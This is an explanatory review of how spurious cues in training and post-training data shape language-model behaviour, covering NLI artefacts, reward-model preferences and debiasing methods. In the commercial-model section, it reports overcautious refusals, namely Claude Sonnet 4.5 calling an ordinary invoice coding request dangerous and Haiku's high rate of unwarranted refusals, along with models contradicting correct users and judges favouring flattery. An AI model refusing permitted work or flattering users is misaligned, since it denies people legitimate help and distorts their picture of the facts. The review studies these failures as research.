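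The smallest model picked up the habits most consistently, but the two larger ones also learned them, and there was no clear trend with size. Larger models did rely less on lexical overlap after fine-tuning on MultiNLI, probably because they learned more from the counterexamples. Size may matter less for these habits because the post-training data contains few counterexamples. If nearly all the Malay replies are short, even a model that learns a lot from rare examples will probably still write short ones. Three habits are too few to settle this, though.

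After training Tülu 3 to imitate replies, its makers trained it on preferences between replies and then on rewards for correct answers. These stages strengthened some of the habits and weakened others, in a pattern that Murray and colleagues could not predict. The habits generally persisted. Even reinforcement learning on maths problems did not stop the model from inventing the output of Python programs.

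### Searching commercial models for failures

The makers of commercial chat models do not publish their training data, so researchers can't use TURF on these models. Murray and colleagues' other tool, SURF, searches for failures and needs only a model's replies. A researcher first describes the failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. In each round, SURF picks combinations of up to five prompt features, and a language model writes roughly 360 prompts with those features. Another language model scores the tested model's replies from 0 to 100 for how badly they fail. The next round favours features from the highest-scoring prompts.

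SURF found failures in all the models tested. GPT-5.1 turned a list of suggestions like "If it's sunny, go for a walk" into Python code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers, and called it dangerous. When a parent wrote that they had accidentally locked a child in a room, Claude Opus 4.5 treated the message as a riddle.

Murray and colleagues give each model's failure rates as percentages of 75 replies per type of failure. The search selected these replies because they scored highly, so the rates do not describe ordinary use. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of 100% for unwarranted refusals, for example, means that all 75 selected replies were unwarranted refusals, not that the model refuses every harmless request. Opus 4.5's rate of 1% suggests that such refusals were harder to find, but a different search might have found more.

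Murray and colleagues reworded the 45 highest-scoring prompts from each search 20 times and collected 100 replies to each version. Failure rates were generally in the tens of per cent, except in the searches for unnecessary maths. The failures therefore persisted across repeated samples and small changes in wording, but the test did not measure how often users write such prompts.

Haiku's rejection of 5+8=13 is the most closely studied of these failures. The model rejected most sums of small numbers, so Murray and colleagues asked about 2+5=7 in many ways, 20 times each.

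| Question | Replies that rejected the sum (%) |
|---|---|
| Is 2 + 5 = 7? | 100 |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100 |
| Is 2.0+5=7? | 100 |
| Is two+5=7? | 65 |
| Is 2+5.0=7? | 5 |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0 |
| Is (2+5)=7? | 0 |
| 2+5=7? | 0 |

Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern in these results. Haiku can't be rejecting the sums because it doesn't know arithmetic, since it accepts the same sums when the question has brackets. But wording alone doesn't explain the rejections either, because Haiku was less likely to reject sums in which the two numbers were equal or one was twice the other. By analogy with Tülu 3, a reasonable guess is that Haiku learned to contradict users from its training data, but this can't be confirmed without access to Anthropic's data.

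These tests also left out the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before a conversation. When Murray and colleagues added the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, failures became much rarer but did not disappear. The instructions may include guidance for such cases, but having more text before the question may also help. Tülu 3 denied fewer true inventions when any other exchange came first, even a training example in which the reply correctly denied a false invention. Its training examples had no such text before the question, so the longer prompt may have resembled them less. People who use a chat model through its maker's app will therefore probably see these failures less often than they occurred in the tests.

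### Sentence patterns as cues

The cue in "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" might be the sentence pattern rather than any one word. Shaib and colleagues define a syntactic template as a sequence of parts of speech that occurs often in the training data. For example, "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle.

To separate the template from the subject area, or domain, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 on 21,606 sentences stating facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as which country a place is in, had its own template. They tested the models on the original wording and on four variations. Three variations replaced words with synonyms, antonyms or random words of the same parts of speech, and the fourth paraphrased the sentence using a different template.

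They also put facts from one domain into another domain's template. Memorised facts should survive this change, but a model that relies on the link between template and domain should do well only when the two match, even if antonyms have changed the meaning. These are the proportions of correct answers from the chat versions of OLMo-2:

| Model | Original wording, matching template | Original wording, other template | Antonyms, matching template | Random words, matching template |
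|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| 7B | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| 13B | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.13 |

Accuracy fell by 41 to 54 percentage points when the template came from another domain, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. The versions without post-training had similar drops. Models can learn to associate a sentence pattern with a kind of answer.

The experiment is less convincing as evidence that models prefer the pattern to the meaning. Shaib and colleagues deliberately wrote every template to say only that two things are related, as in "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". The meaning of this sentence doesn't indicate that it should end with a country. The template was the only sign of which kind of fact was wanted, so it was reasonable for a model to rely on it.

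The antonyms are an imperfect test too. One antonym version says a place is "perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" its country. Lacking a detachment means, if anything, being connected, so the expected answer still makes some sense. When random words removed all meaning, accuracy was at most 0.24. The models needed more than the right sequence of parts of speech, although the example "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" suggests otherwise.

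Shaib and colleagues then tested models without fine-tuning them, using tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions written from fixed templates. One task was to classify the sentiment of tweets, and another used the SNLI sentence pairs. The table shows the proportion of correct answers after the researchers replaced template words with synonyms.

| Model | Tweets, in-domain | Tweets, cross-domain | SNLI pairs, in-domain | SNLI pairs, cross-domain |
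|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

The drops look large, but the method makes some drop likely whatever the cause. Shaib and colleagues did not know which templates each model had seen with which items, so they inferred this from the models' answers. They counted a template as in-domain for an item if the model answered correctly with the template's original wording, and as cross-domain otherwise. A template that leads a model to a wrong answer for any reason therefore counts as cross-domain, and the model will probably still answer wrongly after a few words are replaced with synonyms. The samples may also be very small. Llama 4's in-domain scores on all four variations of the tweet task are multiples of one sixth, as they would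 be with only six items.

Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because they could not confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2. They interpret Llama 4's steady scores on the SNLI pairs as a sign of memorisation. They did not test reasoning models. They also report that sentence patterns can affect whether a model refuses a harmful request.

### Cues planted on purpose

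Researchers can also study the effect of post-training data by deliberately adding a cue. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted a pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training data for three Llama chat models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They compared three training methods: supervised training, which teaches a model to imitate good replies; DPO, which raises the probability of a preferred reply relative to a rejected one; and KTO, which learns from replies marked as good or bad.

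The table shows the three models' average accuracy, in per cent, on ordinary test items, first with 10% of the data affected and then with 90%.

| Task and pattern in the good replies | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: contain "the", "number" or "in" | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths: answer is between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Reading: contain a certain word | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
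| Reading: contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Reading: come from late in the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Reading: say there is no answer | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

Planting a word or a date in nearly all the good replies hardly changed accuracy. This may be because the test counted only right answers, and a model can learn to add the word or date and still answer correctly. The "nobody" cue in SNLI is different because a model can use it instead of the core feature to predict the label. Accuracy fell most when training mostly rewarded replies saying there was no answer, which teaches a model not to answer.

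Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods are often more robust in maths and supervised training in reading. But the methods that were more accurate in each area were more accurate at both levels of the pattern, so the difference is weak evidence of how they handle it. The comparison is also uneven, because supervised training went through the data three times, compared with once for the preference methods, and used a step size four to seven times as large. The study had no version without the pattern, so it could not detect any damage already done at 10%.

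### Reward models that like jargon

In preference training, developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of replies, then use its scores to train the chat model. If the reward model has learned to associate certain features with good replies, the chat model can raise its score by producing those features.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features of replies: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite replies to 100 questions to add more of that feature while keeping the rest the same. To add jargon, for example, it changed "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" to a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". They compared the choices of four reward models, and of three chat models acting as judges, with the majority view of three people.

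Across the five features, the models disagreed with people on 39.4% of the pairs. Reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with people more than half the time. They disagreed on only about 15% of the pairs with added lists, because people liked lists too. The chat models chose the more flattering reply about 75% to 85% of the time, while people did so about 50% of the time.

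The reward models were all trained on the same public preference dataset, so Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cues in a sample of 2,500 pairs of replies from it. When only one reply used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was only 54.4%, though the reward models strongly favoured it. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models exaggerate small imbalances in the data. Another possibility is that replies with jargon in the original data also tended to be more expert, and that people chose them for their expertise while the reward models learned to favour the vocabulary.

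The researchers then added training pairs in which the worse reply had more of a given feature, such as jargon. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 17.1 percentage points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness, but rose slightly for lists and flattery. The preferences therefore depend partly on the training data, although this doesn't prove that the original imbalance caused them. The researchers did not train any chat models with these reward models, so they did not measure how far the preferences carry over into replies.

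### Goblins in ordinary conversations

In *Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI describes a case in which a reward affected what users saw. With GPT-5.1, its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After that model's launch in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, according to OpenAI figures quoted in The Indian Express' *ChatGPT’s goblin problem* (2026).

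Replies to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per reply as in the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's instructions call for playful language, so this difference alone does not show that training was responsible. But OpenAI also checked the reward it had used to train the personality, and found that in all the datasets checked, it tended to score replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other replies to the same problem.

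For this reward, the creature words were a cue for playful writing. The remaining third of the mentions came from replies without the Nerdy setting. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports OpenAI's explanation that a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other settings.

These figures come from ordinary use, unlike Murray and colleagues' failure rates. But they are the company's own, and a 175% rise doesn't show how common the word was to begin with. The case also concerns a choice of metaphor, not wrong answers.

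OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 still showed the habit in early testing with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) reports that the model OpenAI released that April came with an instruction not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless clearly relevant.

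## Is every association between a word and an answer an error?

A playful reply doesn't have to mention goblins, and a hypothesis can contain "nobody" without contradicting its premise. But the word "excellent" in a film review is evidence that the reviewer liked the film, and a model that ignored it would judge reviews less accurately. Researchers disagree about whether to call this association spurious as well.

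### Competency problems

Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature carries any information about the label on its own. For every feature x_i and each of K labels y, this means

p(y | x_i) = 1/K

If the features are words, each word should appear equally often under every label. Any departure counts as spurious, including the link between "amazing" and positive reviews. Gardner and colleagues accept that most reviews with "amazing" are positive, and that a program built only to sort reviews should use the word. They are concerned with tests of understanding. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can be negated or sarcastic, so a test that a model can pass by spotting the word does not measure competence.

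They look for departures with the z-score introduced earlier. SNLI contains about 28,000 different words, and some will look skewed by luck, so they divide their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000. This puts the threshold at about z = 5. Suppose a word occurs 10,000 times, 4,000 of them in entailments:

z = (0.40 − 0.333) / √(0.333 × 0.667 / 10,000) = 14.1

The word fails the test by a wide margin, but it would have passed with only 100 occurrences (z = 1.4). In SNLI, the two words with the highest scores for "neutral" are "for" and "to", which are both very common.

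Gardner and colleagues argue that human writers will almost always produce skewed associations between words and answers, because any tendency to discard less expected pairings is enough to create them. The instructions, the source texts and social prejudice can all cause this tendency. Hiring more writers evens out individual habits but not shared ones.

Their conclusion that larger datasets will depart further from the ideal is true only in the sense that the departures become easier to detect. In a task with two labels, if a writer discards one in ten of the negative items containing "amazing", the share of remaining items with that word that are positive is 0.526. This share crosses the threshold only once the word has occurred about 9,000 times. In a large enough dataset, nearly every word will cross it, including many that would hardly help a model.

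To show that slight skews matter, Gardner and colleagues trained a small model on SNLI, then gave it single words with no other text. The 50 words most strongly linked to entailment raised its probability of "entailment" by 14.7 percentage points compared with the 50 most weakly linked. The differences were 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. But the model had no other evidence to use, and as they acknowledge, it may treat the same word differently in a full sentence.

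### What perfect balance would remove

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, take the strict view further to show where it leads. If any word can mislead a model, so can any pair of words. They give this small training set:

| Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once under each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' condition. A model could still memorise the four word pairs and then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Preventing this would require balancing word pairs as well, and then longer combinations. Once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, each text is equally likely to have either label, so a model has nothing left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that any intermediate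 level of balancing would remove all the spurious links and still leave enough useful information. They object to perfect balance but agree that partial balancing can help.

They also argue that perfect balance would be undesirable even if it were possible. The answer to "Who is the president of the U.S.?" depends on whether the conversation is about today, 2019 or a television series. Without context, a sensible reader assumes the question is about the current president. People also assume that someone who receives a gift will be pleased, though some gifts are unwelcome. Readers need such defaults because texts leave so much unstated, and a model trained on a fully balanced dataset would not learn them.

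Defaults can be wrong. Schwartz and Stanovsky mention that people often take a country's biggest city, such as Istanbul, for its capital, which is the same mistake as completing "The capital of Canada is" with "Toronto". A model should also remain somewhat uncertain when it relies on a default. They gave a RoBERTa model the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could be praise or complaint. The model called it positive with 99.99% confidence, apparently because of "great" or "surprise". They acknowledge that one sentence doesn't show how common this is, but here the model's confidence is at least as much at fault as the association.

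### Uninformative and irrelevant are different

Gardner and colleagues require that a word on its own be uninformative about the right answer. A word can also be irrelevant in the sense that replacing it would not change the right answer. Eisenstein (2022) uses simple review sentences in *Informativeness and Invariance* to show that neither property implies the other.

Suppose that 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive and 80% of those about sushi are negative, because the reviewers prefer pizza. The word "pizza" then helps predict sentiment. But replacing it with "sushi" doesn't change the sentiment, since "the sushi was amazing" is as positive as "the pizza was amazing".

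The opposite happens if these four sentences are equally common:

| Sentence | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| The pizza is delicious | positive |
| The pizza isn't disappointing | positive |
| The pizza is disappointing | negative |
| The pizza isn't delicious | negative |

"Is", "isn't", "delicious" and "disappointing" each occur once under each label, so none of them predicts the label on its own, but changing any one of them reverses the sentiment.

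Ordinary writing is rarely so balanced. If reviewers negate one sentence in ten, whatever their opinion, sentences containing "delicious" will be positive 90% of the time. This can happen without anyone being biased or careless, so a failed test is weak evidence that something went wrong in collecting the data.

Eisenstein concludes that identifying harmful associations takes both counts and knowledge of the task. In a food review, someone has to know that the adjective determines the sentiment and the food doesn't. This knowledge also helps to predict which associations will stop holding. Reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as an insult.

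### Words that are necessary but not sufficient

Negation is harder to classify. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, compare it with a director's name. "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" is positive whoever the director is. But given the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", a reader who can't see the word "not" can't tell whether the hypothesis contradicts the premise. A model has to use both that word and the rest of the sentence.

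Joshi and colleagues describe the difference with two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that an item with the feature and the label would lose the label if something else replaced the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that an item with neither would gain the label if someone added the feature.

A director's name is unlikely to be either necessary or sufficient for sentiment. The word "not" is often necessary for a contradiction but seldom sufficient. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. They admit that this may be too strict, because context can alter the effect of almost any word.

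They also class lexical overlap as necessary for entailment, which is less convincing. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", and replacing "actor" with "teacher" breaks the entailment. But this replacement changes the meaning as well as the overlap. In another of their examples, "An actor paid the doctor", the overlap is lower and the entailment still holds. The entailment requires words with the right meaning, but not necessarily the same words.

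Still, the distinction predicts some experimental results. Joshi and colleagues planted "!!" in MultiNLI as a sign of the neutral label. When they then removed the information about "!!" from RoBERTa's representations, accuracy hardly changed. When they removed the information about overlap instead, accuracy fell sharply on non-entailed items with high overlap. This suggests that RoBERTa encodes overlap together with information it needs for the task.

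The distinction also affects how one should test a model. A tester can change an irrelevant feature and check that the answer stays the same, but has to keep a necessary feature and change the rest of the item, which can introduce new difficulties. RoBERTa-large got 56.2% of the non-entailed items in HANS right, but 93.6% of the non-entailed MultiNLI items in which the hypothesis shared more than 80% of its words with the premise. Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to grammar in HANS that is rare in MultiNLI, such as passives. The complete overlap in every HANS item may also contribute, since Rajaee and colleagues found that BERT's worst failures occurred only when overlap was complete.

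### The causal definition

On the causal definition, a feature is spurious if changing it alone should leave the answer unchanged. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this into a condition on a model *f*. Let Z be the thing that should not matter, and X(z) the text as it would have been if Z had had the value z. The model is counterfactually invariant to Z if

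f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

A sentiment model should, for example, give the same answer for "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food". Under this definition, "excellent" is not spurious, because changing it to "terrible" should change the answer.

Applying the definition requires knowledge that a dataset does not contain. Someone has to decide what should not matter, which Veitch and colleagues say depends on the application. Using a film's genre to predict its rating may be reasonable for one purpose and not for another. We also never observe how a text would have read if one attribute had been different. Swapping "Mexican" for "Indian" is easy, but it is hard to rewrite a whole review with the opposite sentiment and keep everything else unchanged.

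The right check also depends on whether the text or the label came first. Readers vote on whether a review is helpful after reading it, so the text influences the label. In cases like this, if a common cause such as the type of product links Z to the label, an invariant model's predictions should have the same distribution whatever the value of Z. A reviewer, however, usually has an opinion before writing, so a label recording that opinion influences the text. The distributions then need to match across values of Z only among items with the same label.

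MultiNLI is of the second kind, since workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a label. Veitch and colleagues trained BERT on it with a penalty for treating hypotheses with and without negation words differently. When the penalty compared only items with the same label, accuracy on the worst group improved considerably, while overall accuracy fell slightly. When it compared all items regardless of label, the model did no better than with ordinary training, so a wrong assumption about how the data arose can make a remedy useless.

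Negation is an awkward case for this definition too. A model whose answer never changed when someone deleted "not" would make obvious mistakes. Veitch and colleagues treat the word as a sign of whether the writer meant to use negation, but no one can edit a writer's intention in a finished text. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes invariance tests, which change something irrelevant and check that the answer stays the same, and complementary sensitivity tests, which make the smallest edit that should change the answer.

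### Do people do the same?

People also let associations affect their reasoning. Many accept this argument: all students read; some people who read also write essays; therefore some students write essays. Far fewer accept it when "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", although both versions have the same invalid form. Psychologists call this a content effect.

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) compares people and five language models on three kinds of problem. On simple comparisons, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, both were usually right and belief made little difference. On arguments like the one about students, both did better when the logically correct answer was also the believable one.

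The third problem was the Wason selection task, in which participants choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. If the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16", the right choices are "beer" and "16". People and models generally did better on realistic rules like this one than on arbitrary ones, though for two of the models the advantage was only marginally significant.

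Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible causes of the effect in models. Models may copy mistakes that people make in the training text, or they may learn that believable statements are more likely to come next, which is usually true. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

The similarity between people and models weakens one argument against models. Razeghi and colleagues argued that a model that has learned to reason should do about equally well on frequent and rare numbers. By a similar standard, few people would count as reasoning, since their accuracy also depends on what a problem is about. Lampinen and colleagues reasonably propose that abstract reasoning is a matter of degree in both people and models.

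But models' similarity to people doesn't excuse their reliance on dataset artefacts. A belief that students write essays comes from knowledge of the world, whereas the link between "sleeping" and contradiction comes from the habits of SNLI's writers. People also didn't share BERT's tendency to answer "entailment" on HANS. Even similar accuracy doesn't establish a similar process. On the Wason task, people tended to choose the cards that the rule mentions, and models made this mistake less often. And when someone uses a model to check arguments, its errors still matter even if people make the same ones.

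More recent models show the effect too, but it shrinks when they reason step by step. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, asked models whether arguments were valid. Answering directly, Qwen2.5-32B recognised 100% of the valid arguments with true conclusions but only 61% of those with false ones. It recognised 98% of the invalid arguments with false conclusions but only 68% of those with true ones. The average of the two gaps is 0.348, on a scale where 1 means the answer depends only on whether the conclusion is true. With step-by-step reasoning, the average fell to 0.096, and for Qwen3-14B it fell from 0.213 to 0.014.

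Bertolazzi and colleagues also found a likely mechanism. They took the average difference between a model's representations of statements it judged true and those it judged false, and added it to the model's representation of an argument. This could change the model's verdict from "invalid" to "valid", so the model does not fully separate truth from validity. None of the ten models they studied had more than 32 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in the largest current models is an open question. Researchers are still working on the problem. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition that lowers a system's score if its judgements of validity depend on whether the conclusion is believable.

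### Which definition fits which claim

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, surveyed how researchers use the term "spurious correlation" and found that very few relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers objected to correlations that were irrelevant to the task, that failed on new data, that a person would not use, or that were socially harmful. A correlation can be open to one of these objections but not another. For example, the height of the tides and the brightness of the night are linked only because both depend on the moon, but one can still help predict the other.

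Gardner and colleagues' condition is useful for claims about a dataset that is meant to test understanding. When single words predict many of the labels, a high score is weak evidence of understanding, whether the words are "sleeping" and "nobody" or "excellent" and "amazing". The size of the skew matters more than whether it is statistically significant.

A claim that a model relies on a spurious cue needs the causal definition, because the claim is about what the model would do if the cue changed. Words like "not" also require Joshi and colleagues' distinction, because using such a word is an error only when the model lets it determine the answer regardless of context.

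Whether an association does harm depends on where people use the model and whom its mistakes affect. A link between pizza and praise may never matter in a guide whose reviewers all like pizza. A link between drinking and drug use is more serious when a model processes patients' notes, even if the two often go together, because doctors may treat a patient based on a false record. Schwartz and Stanovsky defend defaults in general but make an exception for social biases, such as links between professions and gender. A translation program may be right more often if it assumes that a nurse is a woman, but its makers can still have good reason to prevent that assumption.

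## Can the cues be removed from the data or the model?

Researchers can weaken a model's reliance on a cue by changing the training data, the way the model trains on it, or the text the model receives. On HANS, where the cue is lexical overlap, these methods have raised BERT's accuracy from about 62% to between 64% and 76%, while usually lowering accuracy on ordinary items by about a point. But the gains often don't carry over to other cues, and many of the methods work only if someone already knows what the cue is.

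### Deleting items

One way to remove the cues is to delete the training items that contain them. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) searched SNLI for patterns of up to three words, possibly with gaps between them, that occur in at least 50 training items and usually go with one label. For example, 99.7% of hypotheses with "tall human" are labelled neutral. They deleted the items that contained such patterns and retrained several models. This table gives the accuracy of one of them, ESIM, in per cent. The hard test items are those whose patterns all point to a wrong label.

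| Training items deleted | Data kept | All test items | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 87.6 | 97.6 | 68.2 |
| with patterns over 80% predictive | 67.4 | 86.2 | 92.1 | 70.9 |
| the same number at random | 67.4 | 86.9 | 97.3 | 67.9 |
| with patterns over 50% predictive | 4.0 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 53.8 |
| the same number at random | 4.0 | 76.8 | 94.6 | 48.9 |

The mild cut raised the score on the hard items by 2.7 points but lowered the overall score by 1.4. The strict cut left so little data that the model did worse than with the full dataset, even on the hard items.

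Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, studied a filter called AFLite that needs no list of phrases. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa-large on a random 10% of the data, use it to compute a representation of every other item, and discard the 10%.
2. Split the remaining items at random. Train a simple linear classifier on the representations in one part and use it to label the other part. Repeat this with many different splits.
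3. Give each item a score, which is the share of these classifiers that labelled it correctly when it was held out.
4. Delete the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number and only above a set threshold.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until few items pass the threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

If simple classifiers repeatedly label an item correctly without having been trained on it, many other items probably share the feature that reveals its label. AFLite treats this as a sign of a spurious cue, but the item may just be easy.

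The filter cut SNLI from 550,000 training items to 182,000. Le Bras and colleagues then trained RoBERTa-large separately on the full, filtered and randomly reduced data, and measured the percentage of non-entailed HANS items that each version classified correctly.

| Training data | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| all of SNLI | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
| random 182,000 | 56.6 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
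| filtered 182,000 | 94.1 | 46.3 | 38.5 |

The comparison with a random subset makes this good evidence, since losing two thirds of the data would otherwise have made the model worse. But on seven other categories of NLI test, filtering changed accuracy by less than three points in either direction. It helped more on Adversarial NLI, a set of deliberately difficult items, with gains of 0.8 to 6.6 points after further training on that set's own data.

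Le Bras and colleagues also used a stricter filter to make SNLI a harder benchmark. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%, which they take as a sign that reported scores are inflated. The drop is partly a result of the method, because the filter deletes the items that are easy to classify from RoBERTa's own representations. When they filtered with representations from the older ESIM model, RoBERTa scored 78.9%. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, and they acknowledge that the filter may remove easy but unbiased items along with the biased ones.

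### Rewriting items

One can add an edited copy of an item with a different label instead of deleting the item. If "The man is sleeping" contradicts one premise but follows from an edited version of that premise, the word "sleeping" no longer predicts the label. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) tested this with SNLI pairs in which people had revised either the premise or the hypothesis.

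| Training data | Original test items (% correct) | Edited test items (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8 | 55.4 |
| 8,300 pairs, original and edited | 73.5 | 67.1 |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4 | 64.3 |

A model trained on 8,300 mixed pairs did better on the edited test items than one trained on 500,000 ordinary pairs. Training on the mixed data also lowered a hypothesis-only classifier's accuracy on the SNLI test set from 69% to 44%, so the edits removed many of the clues in the hypotheses. However, the model trained on mixed pairs scored four points lower on original items than one trained on the same number of original pairs. The edited test items also came from the same procedure as the edited training items, so some of the gain may reflect the editors' habits.

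Editors can introduce cues just as the original writers did. For instance, if many of them add "not" to change a label, they strengthen the link between negation and contradiction. According to *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023), Joshi and He (2022) found that edited data can worsen a model's other spurious correlations.

Language models can write the edited copies more cheaply than people can. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) generated training texts in the style of film reviews with the sentiment reversed, allowing larger changes than the usual minimal edits. Sentiment classifiers trained on these texts did better on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text, and in some settings the generated texts worked better than edits by people. But generated text can have artefacts of its own. When GPT-4 wrote hypotheses, 96% of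 their labels could be predicted from the hypotheses alone.

### Balancing thousands of words at once

Serrano and colleagues kept every item and changed only how much each one counted in training. They first needed a way to detect a model's bias with ordinary test items, which may be skewed like the training data, so they split the test items containing a given word into those with the word's usual label and those with another label. A model that doesn't use the link between the word and its usual label should be about equally accurate on both groups.

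Serrano and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether luck could explain their results. The test calculates how often the same number of right answers, distributed at random, would favour the usual labels at least as much. Suppose ten test items contain "nobody", six of them labelled contradiction, the word's usual label, and a model gets all six contradictions and one other item right. Of the 120 ways to choose which seven items are right, four include all six contradictions, so the probability is 4/120, or 0.033. They pooled the 50 words most strongly linked to each label, leaving out very common words such as "the", and ran one test per model.

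They then looked for a set of weights that would give each label an equal share of the weight for every word. In SNLI this meant balancing 3,866 words at once. An exact solution probably does not exist, so they minimised the squared deviations from balance. The procedure failed on MultiNLI, which was fairly balanced to begin with. It worked on SNLI, on Quora Question Pairs, and on QNLI, where a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The table shows the average distance from balance, where 0 is perfect balance.

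| Dataset | Single words, before | Single words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| Quora | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

Balance improved for single words but worsened for pairs of adjacent words. The invented NLI dataset suggests why. Of its 40 "nobody" items, 36 are contradictions and one is an entailment. Balancing the word means giving that one entailment as much weight as all 36 contradictions together, which strongly ties any word pair in that item to entailment.

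RoBERTa-large still showed the bias after training on the reweighted data. For SNLI, the probability of getting its results by chance rose from below 10⁻²² to about 10⁻¹⁴, which is still negligible. The Quora results were similar. The bias became undetectable only on QNLI, where the evidence had been weak from the start. Small networks without pre-training were also biased, so pre-training can't be the only source.

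Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to reduce bias. This is a serious warning about reweighting, but the result has limits. On SNLI, reweighting reduced the average imbalance by only 30%. The probabilities measure the strength of the evidence for bias, not the size of the bias, so a rise from 10⁻²² to 10⁻¹⁴ could accompany a considerable improvement. Some of the remaining gap may also come from low-quality examples. "Favorite" usually signals a neutral hypothesis, because photo captions rarely reveal anyone's preferences, and Serrano and colleagues suggest that the exceptions could sometimes be of lower quality.

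The failure also fits what Sagawa and colleagues found with images, where reweighting did little for models large enough to fit every training item. This is weaker evidence about the effect of adding new items.

### Letting a simple model account for the cue

Another approach leaves the data alone and gives the model less reason to learn the cue. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a simple model that can use only the cue. They then train the main model together with it, in what is called a product of experts. If *p* is the main model's probability for a label and *b* the cue-only model's, the combined prediction is

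p̂(label) ∝ p(label) × b(label)

Training adjusts only the main model, to make the combined prediction fit the data. After training, the cue-only model is thrown away.

Suppose the cue-only model has learned the label shares for "nobody" in the invented dataset, which are 0.90 for contradiction, 0.075 for neutral and 0.025 for entailment. The main model starts by giving each label a probability of one third, so the combined prediction matches the cue-only model's. For each item, training pushes the main model by the gap between the combined prediction and the right answer.

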